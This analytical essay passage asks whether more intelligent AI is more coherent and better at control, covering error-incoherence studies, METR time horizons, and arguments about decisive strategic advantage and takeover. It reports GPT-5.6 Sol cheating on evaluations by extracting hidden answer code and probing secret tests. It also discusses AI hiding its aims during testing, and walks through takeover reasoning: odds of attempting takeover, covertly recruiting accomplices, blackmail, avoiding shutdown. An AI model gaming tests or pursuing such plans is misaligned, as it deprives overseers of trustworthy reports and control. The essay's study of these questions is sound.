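On a set of mostly easy tests, improvement can instead lower error-incoherence. Suppose a model passes each of 90 tests 90 per cent of the time and always fails ten others. Its error-incoherence is 43 per cent. If it improves to 99 per cent on the 90 tests but still always fails the other ten, its error-incoherence falls to 8 per cent, because nearly all the remaining errors come from those ten tests.

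### What the experiments found

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of Chinese models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The team mainly used a version of the measure based on the logarithms of probabilities for the multiple-choice questions, but squared errors gave similar patterns. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt when asked about being disconnected.

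The clearest finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. To control for difficulty, the team split the attempts at each question at the median length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors in the longer half were considerably less consistent.

That doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer on attempts where it is already confused. When the team gave the models a larger reasoning budget, which encourages them to think for longer on every question, errors became slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4. Confusion therefore seems more likely to be the cause of long reasoning than the result.

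The effect of model size on consistency varied with question difficulty and model family. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the team describes the latter trend as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. As in the software example, ordinary improvement could cause the difference between easy and hard questions. On easy questions, larger models may make fewer occasional slips but still make the mistakes they make every time, while on hard questions they may sometimes succeed where smaller models always failed.

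In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, they finished closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The team concludes that the networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to reach it reliably. But the networks chose their steps without randomness, and the variance came from their different starting points. The experiment therefore did not measure inconsistency between repeated attempts at the same task.

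Averaging several answers makes errors more consistent. Averaging $E$ independent answers divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance 0.3, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence from 75 to 23 per cent. The team confirmed the effect with o4-mini, using up to 32 answers at a time. This works for exam questions, but not for actions that can't be repeated and averaged, such as surgery.

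### Consistency in newer models

The closest comparable measurements on newer models come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and at 26 customer-service tasks. If a model succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

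$$(2p-1)^2$$

A model that succeeds every time scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their attempts vary more. But a model that always fails scores 1, the same as a model that always succeeds. As a failing model improves, its score falls to 0 when it succeeds half the time, then rises again. Smaller models may therefore score as consistent partly because they fail some tasks every time.

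Other kinds of reliability did improve. The newest models judged their own chances of success more accurately, and they broke the customer-service rules, such as those against unauthorised changes to a booking, much less often. Capable models are still inconsistent, like the AI agents whose orders differed between identical runs of the Beer Game, but none of these measurements shows that inconsistency generally grows with capability.

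### The critique and the replies

Critics objected to the word "incoherence", which suggests an agent that doesn't know what it wants, but the measure only records whether an agent's failures repeat. A superintelligence that dominated the world and made tiny random mistakes would score close to 1, while a broken program that always printed the same wrong answer would score 0. Critics also pointed out that in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random is the best strategy.

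One of the paper's authors agreed that calling the measure "coherence" had caused confusion, and the team renamed it error-incoherence. In another reply, the authors conceded that they had written the accompanying blog post in haste and that parts of it were sloppy. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". The paper's abstract still emphasises that larger models were more incoherent in several settings.

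The revised paper reverses the raters' coherence rankings and now calls the result error-incoherence, but that name doesn't fit the survey. The raters answered a question about an entity's goals and whether it undermined itself, not about whether its errors were consistent.

Critics raised a second dispute, over what the results imply for future AI. The team takes the results as evidence that AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Critics replied that errors a small model makes for lack of ability reveal little about the goals of a superintelligence. They added that an AI with hidden aims would behave well during tests, so testers would see only its minor slips.

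An author answered that such an AI would consistently bring about an outcome its makers didn't want, which counts as bias. That is correct by definition, but it doesn't help anyone detect the bias if the unwanted outcome comes only after testing. The same author argued that trends measured in today's models are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments. Such trends have often continued as models grew, but this one depends on task difficulty and varies between model families.

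The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than its measurements. Hägele and colleagues write that systems which optimise a fixed goal are vanishingly rare among possible systems of the same general kind, so nobody should expect AI to become one without considerable effort. Critics answered that systems which write grammatical English are just as rare, yet developers have trained many. One author accepted the comparison and said that developers have to work hard for every such property. AI companies do work hard to make their models complete tasks. The authors' remaining point is that this effort reduces errors overall, without specifically targeting the inconsistent share.

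### Which kind of coherence control requires

People in this debate use "coherence" for at least four properties, and an agent can have some of them without the others.

| Property | An example that has it | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent errors | A clock that is always ten minutes slow | A clock that is a second fast or slow at random |
| Few errors | An experienced typist | A beginner |
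| A single simple goal | A thermostat | A parent |
| Parts that do not work against each other | A well-rehearsed orchestra | A person who sets an alarm and then switches it off |

Control does not require consistent errors. Suppose a controller halves any deviation from its target at each step but then adds an error of its own, one unit in size. If the error always points the same way, the deviation settles at 2, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2. If its direction is random, the typical deviation $d$ satisfies

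$$d^2=\tfrac14d^2+1$$

and settles at about 1.15. The two controllers make errors of the same size, with an error-incoherence of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the second holds the variable closer to its target. A consistent error does have one advantage, which is that a controller can learn to cancel it, as someone with a slow clock can add ten minutes.

How accurate an agent must be to control a system depends on the feedback it gets and on what is at stake. A thermostat can switch on a minute late every time and still keep a room comfortable. An agent needs to be much more accurate if its mistakes are irreversible, or if it finds out about them too late to correct them.

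An agent with many goals can still control a variable, as long as its target for that variable doesn't keep changing. The US Federal Reserve must by law pursue both stable prices and maximum employment, and inflation still stayed close to 2 per cent for most of the 2010s. Many of Sohl-Dickstein's raters may have taken coherence to mean having a single simple goal, since two of the three wordings asked about goals. If so, they may only have judged that more intelligent beings want more things.

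Control requires that an agent's parts don't work against each other. Suppose a room has a heater that runs below 22 degrees and an air conditioner that runs above 20. Either machine could keep the room comfortable in the right season, but between 20 and 22 degrees both run at once, and more powerful machines would only waste more electricity. If greater intelligence made an agent's parts conflict more in this way, it could undermine the agent's control.

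Even if more intelligent agents act less coherently, they would be worse at control only if the loss of coherence outweighed the gain in ability. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. If raw capability doubles from 10 to 20 and the coherent fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.6, effective capability still rises from 8 to 12. So the hot mess theory could be true and more intelligent agents could still be better at control.

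### How long a task AI agents can complete

Long tasks provide a practical test of whether an agent's actions work together. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

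METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. An agent that kept undoing its own work would fail at such a task.

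GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

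A simple model shows how much steadier an agent has to be to do this. Suppose each minute of human work contains one chance to ruin the task, with probability $s$, and the agent never repairs a mistake. It completes a task of $n$ minutes with probability $(1-s)^n$, so its 50 per cent horizon is

$$n\approx\frac{\ln2}{s}$$

$s$ is about 0.5 per cent for a horizon of 137 minutes and about 0.03 per cent, some 17 times lower, for a 40-hour week. The agent could also reach the longer horizon by making mistakes as often as before but repairing 94 per cent of them. Either way, its actions must fit together over a much longer piece of work. This progress is strong evidence against the claim that more capable agents increasingly undermine themselves, at least in software.

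The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra reports a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in its enlarged set. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase in task length from three minutes to 30 was much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

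METR's data also show that error-incoherence is a poor guide to ability. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, only a sixth of its total error came from inconsistency. By this measure its failures were mostly coherent, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish between failing the same way each time and failing in a new way on every attempt.

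Some agents work steadily towards an outcome that their users do not want. METR (2026) found more cheating attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. An agent coherent enough to cheat may be very capable of control, but the people who gave it the task have less control over the agent.

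Progress has been slower on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on these tasks too. Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

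The gap also appears in everyday work. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who analysed internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For real-world tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, Naam estimated time horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

A programmer, human or artificial, can test each change and learn within seconds whether it worked. An agent that chooses a research direction or an economic policy may wait years to see the result, and by then other causes will have affected it. The agent can stay consistent throughout that time and still be unable to tell which of its decisions to correct.

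## Whether outdoing rivals or rebuilding the system is enough

An agent that cannot tell which of its economic policies worked may still beat rivals that understand even less. Or it might replace the economy with a simpler system that it can run. These are probably the strongest arguments for the power of intelligence, because both start from the premise that some systems are beyond any agent's control.

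### The argument from a decisive lead

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The book and Yudkowsky's writing on intelligence together suggest the following argument.

1. Humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent.
2. AI can become better than humans at the skills that win power.
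3. One AI can get so far ahead that nobody can stop it.
4. An AI with such a lead would use it.

Therefore a superintelligent AI could take over the world, whether or not it could forecast the weather or prevent recessions.

Yudkowsky defends the first premise in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Early humans had no claws, armour or venom, and nobody watching them would have expected them to melt iron or edit DNA. He thinks people make the same mistake when they ask where an AI would get money or a body, since the first humans had no money or machines either. Bostrom compares humanity's future with the present position of gorillas, whose fate depends more on humans than on themselves.

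For the second premise, Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his book, lists them as strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to increase one's own intelligence. Chess and mathematics are not among them, so success at either is only indirect evidence for this premise.

The word "intelligence" must also keep the same meaning throughout the argument. Häggström (2021) discusses an objection by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who say that the usual argument for AI risk switches from general intelligence to a narrower, instrumental kind. If general intelligence includes the ability to rethink one's goals, an AI with more of it than humans have might give up a dangerous goal. The argument about power can avoid this objection if "intelligence" means only the ability to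 achieve goals.

The fourth premise is about motive. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not conquer the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks many of the reasons for such restraint would not apply to an AI. Most people, for example, would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that valued its second million as much as its first would accept any odds better than even.

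Its decision would also depend on what it could get peacefully. Suppose an AI can achieve a share of its goals by obeying the law, all of them by a successful takeover, and none if a takeover fails. An attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than that share. An AI that could peacefully achieve 10 per cent of its goals might attempt a takeover with an 11 per cent chance of success, but one that could achieve 95 per cent would need a chance above 95 per cent. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), observes that taking over the universe would help with almost any human goal but is far too difficult to be worth considering. She doubts that AI would find it so much easier that it became the obvious choice.

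### Whether a lead would last

The third premise requires a lead that rivals cannot close. Bostrom describes the speed of AI progress with the formula

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R}$$

where $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ (optimisation power) is the effort that goes into improving it, and $R$ (recalcitrance) is how hard it is to improve further. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that $O$ is proportional to $I$, and that two projects follow the same path a year apart.

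| Difficulty of further progress | How intelligence grows | Ratio of leader to follower |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to $I$ | By a fixed amount each year | Shrinks towards 1 |
| Stays the same | By a fixed percentage each year | Stays the same |
| Falls in proportion to $1/I$ | Faster and faster | Grows without limit |

Self-improvement alone does not guarantee a decisive lead. For example, if two projects each gain one unit of capability a year, the leader has twice as much as the follower when they have two units and one, but only 10% more when they have 11 and ten.

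The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that progress gets harder because researchers find the easiest ideas first. By one estimate he cites, doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks. If experiments take up a fifth of a research project's time, and AI makes all the other work instantaneous, the project speeds up only fivefold.

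The best reply to Thorstad is that AI can supply the extra researchers needed as progress gets harder. Chip density kept doubling for decades because research effort grew along with the difficulty. If the length of software tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a project with a six-month lead could complete tasks about three times as long as its rival could. That would be a large commercial advantage, but it seems unlikely to be enough for world domination unless progress became much faster.

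### What made humans dominant

Grace disputes the first premise by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to the knowledge, tools and trading partners he inherited. Human brains have changed little in the past 12,000 years, so greater individual intelligence cannot explain much of the population's growth over that time from a few million to more than eight billion.

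Intelligent people can be helpless without local knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but probably did not prepare it safely. John King, another member of the expedition, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Experiments with apes suggest that learning from others is a large part of the human advantage. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave similar tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as copying a demonstrated solution, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about 35 per cent.

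But culture doesn't explain human power on its own. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, and they have had just as long to accumulate knowledge. Human intelligence let people build up a large stock of discoveries, which then made each person's intelligence far more useful. Since each multiplies the effect of the other, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of human power comes from either.

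Grace concedes that this account may even favour AI. An AI can read much of what people have written, and she guesses that AI systems will coordinate better than people do. But the account undermines the idea that an AI slightly more intelligent than a person would soon outdo humanity. The Manhattan Project employed about 100,000 people and took several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. A single AI of his ability would be similarly limited, though a million copies of it might not be. Grace therefore treats the total amount of AI thinking, and how much of it serves the AI's own goals, as open questions that are missing from the usual argument.

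Human dominance also gives less control than the comparison with gorillas suggests. A settler released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, and within decades there were hundreds of millions. In 1950 the government introduced myxomatosis, a virus that at first killed nearly every rabbit it infected. Milder strains soon spread, the rabbits evolved resistance, and their numbers recovered. People remained dominant in Australia throughout, but they could not keep the rabbit population as low as they wanted.

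### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they argue that intelligence alone does not provide it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A company still has to test a product, train its staff and obtain permits, however good the AI is.

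Differences among people give some support to the view that greater intelligence is useful but doesn't bring domination. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. In Sweden, where men took intelligence tests when called up for military service, a 2018 study found that the median head of a large company had scored higher than about 83 per cent of men, so hundreds of thousands of Swedish men had scored higher still.

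One answer is that humans are so alike that their differences reveal little about superintelligence. Grace replies that people vary widely, at least in some skills. In chess, the gap between the best and worst human players may be as large as that between an amateur and someone who moves at random. But a superintelligence would, by definition, differ from the average human more than any person does, so the objection can't settle what it could do.

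Scott Alexander, in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, answers that AI will soon improve itself so much that such claims about what it can't do will no longer matter. This assumes that greater ability can overcome the external limits, which is the point in dispute. Some of those limits are much easier to overcome than others. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, suggests asking what materials each route to power requires. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, and biological weapons need a laboratory, but a cyberattack needs only a computer. A hacker also doesn't need a permit, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker for hacking than for manufacturing.

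They also argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI. A rogue AI has less of an advantage over a company whose staff have the same forecasting software. But people may become the slow part of such a team. In chess, teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone, whereas a human partner now adds little.

Adam Elkus makes a different objection in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He argues that any agent that needs people will find them hard to manage, and he borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for the way the world frustrates plans. Vladimir Putin had dictatorial power when he invaded Ukraine in 2022, but he planned largely in secret, and informants, spies and officers reported what he wanted to hear. People also deceive machines. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, have worked together to trick the companies' software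 into raising fares.

But friction affects every side, so an agent can win by suffering less from it than its opponents. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and depended on local allies who had their own aims. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He took the city the next year, helped by tens of thousands of allied warriors and a smallpox epidemic. Such examples are a biased sample, because people remember the expeditions that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had once been sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Elkus himself accepts that friction does not decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

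### Smallpox and scientific forestry

The second argument is that an agent that cannot control a system may be able to remove the troublesome parts or replace the whole system with a simpler one. This works only if the simplified system still does what the agent needs.

Smallpox eradication is the best example of success. In 1967, when the World Health Organization intensified its campaign, the disease still infected more than ten million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Yudkowsky fairly lists the cure of smallpox among the achievements of intelligence, but eradication came 181 years after Edward Jenner's first vaccination and required tens of thousands of health workers and vaccine from the United States and the Soviet Union.

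The campaign did not have to predict where people would travel or whom they would meet. Suppose each patient would infect five others in a population with no immunity. If a share $v$ of people are immune, and health workers prevent a share $c$ of the remaining infections by isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts, each patient infects on average

$$R=5\,(1-v)(1-c)$$

others. The disease dies out if $R$ stays below 1. With vaccination alone, more than 80 per cent of people must be immune. If only half are immune but health workers prevent 70 per cent of the remaining infections, $R$ is 0.75. A thousand cases then shrink to about 56 after ten rounds of infection, or roughly five months. William Foege used this approach in eastern Nigeria in late 1966, when he had too little vaccine for everyone, and it became central to the worldwide campaign.

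Smallpox was an unusually easy target. It had no animal host, nearly every patient developed a visible rash, and vaccination worked even a few days after exposure. Polio is harder to trace because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. The WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria ran from 1955 to 1969 and failed, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT. Eradication, unlike most control problems, can also be finished. Once no cases are left, the number stays at zero without further vaccination, whereas a central bank can never stop managing inflation.

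Scientific forestry, which the political scientist James C. Scott describes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), shows how simplification can fail. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady, predictable supply of timber. They replaced mixed forests with straight rows of Norway spruce, all the same age, and cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood. Workers with little training could then count the trees and fell them in order. But nearby peasants lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the foresters' tables.

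The first crop grew very well, partly because the old forest had left rich soil. The problems became clear only after about a century, when the second crop had grown. Scott cites an estimate that timber production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of spruce. Storms and insects also did more damage, because all the trees were vulnerable to the same threats. Foresters then tried to restore what they had removed by putting up nesting boxes for birds and having schoolchildren look after ant colonies.

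The plantations in Scott's account supplied timber for generations, and many of the old forests were already in poor condition from overuse. His account is therefore not quite the story of collapse that people sometimes take it for. But the plantations have remained vulnerable. Between 2018 and 2021 Germany lost trees on about 500,000 hectares, nearly 5 per cent of its forest, largely because drought had left spruce unable to resist bark beetles.

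More intelligent foresters might have foreseen some of this, but important facts were still unknown. Biologists did not recognise until the 1880s how widely trees depend on fungi around their roots. Foresight might not have changed the decision either. At 3 per cent interest, money grows about 10.6-fold in 80 years, the usual time between planting and felling. So a forester who cared only about money would have valued the loss of a quarter of the second harvest at only about 2 per cent of the first harvest.

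An AI that wanted to replace a human economy would face the same difficulty. It would have to know which functions people perform, including those that Hayek thought no planner could list. An AI indifferent to human welfare would have fewer functions to preserve. It might need only mines, power stations and chip factories, as the foresters needed only timber. But it could discover too late what those facilities depended on.

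### Control over people

Until machines can run everything, an AI that wants power needs people's help. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may limit how far a superintelligence could manipulate people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. If tiny differences in a brain can grow until they change what a person does, even a superintelligence could not always predict how someone will respond, which would make precise, long-term control harder. It is unknown whether the whole brain amplifies differences in this way.

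But persuasion doesn't require a long forecast, because a persuader hears each reply and can adjust the next argument to it. Someone who wants to influence thousands of people only needs to know how they respond on average.

AI is already better at persuading people than skilled humans are, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their own topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. It also raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

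The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, experts they had coached did as well. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that tools matter more than minds, since a debater with good software could also supply facts quickly. But the findings count against their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The donations are the closest test of that prediction, though an imperfect one, because people who give to a children's charity may be doing what they want.

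A small shift in opinion can decide a close election, as in 2016, when about 78,000 votes in three states decided the US presidential election. Changing the result of an election gives influence but not control, because the persuader cannot choose how the winner will govern. Opponents can also use persuasive AI, and voters may become more suspicious of it.

A conspiracy needs a few committed accomplices instead of a small shift in average opinion. Suppose an AI approaches people one at a time, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of agreeing to help and a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If it contacts 5,000 people and nobody intervenes, it will almost certainly find a helper. But the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is only

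$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.01}\approx9\%$$

A superintelligence could improve these odds by choosing whom to approach, hiding what the work was for, or paying people for ordinary jobs that look harmless on their own. None of the persuasion experiments tested how well AI can do any of this.

### Disrupting and governing

Breaking a complex system is usually easier than running one. Suppose a power grid has 20 parts that must all work, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of disabling each. The chance of disabling at least one is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88 per cent. The operators have to protect all 20. Spare parts and quick repairs reduce the attacker's advantage, but an attacker does not have to predict what will happen after a blackout.

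Different dangers from AI require different amounts of control.

| Danger | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Mass death or the collapse of society | Get past the safeguards once |
| Blackmail | Make a believable threat and avoid being switched off |
| Permanent rule | Stop every new rival and keep its own machines running |
| A world remade to a detailed plan | Keep many variables in range for a long time |

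A decisive strategic advantage belongs in the third row. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, or the threat of it, because a ruler may have to be safe from both present and future attacks. The basic argument that AI could be catastrophic depends only on the first row. An engineered virus could kill millions of people even if its maker couldn't predict or stop its spread, so the limits that chaos and human reactions place on control offer little protection against it.

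Those limits matter more if the AI is trying to survive. An AI that destroyed the economy would lose the people who repair its power lines and make its chips. To do without them safely, it would first need machines to replace them, and it would have to keep those machines supplied and working for years. A person using AI to cause a disaster, or an AI that was not trying to survive, could act before such machines existed.
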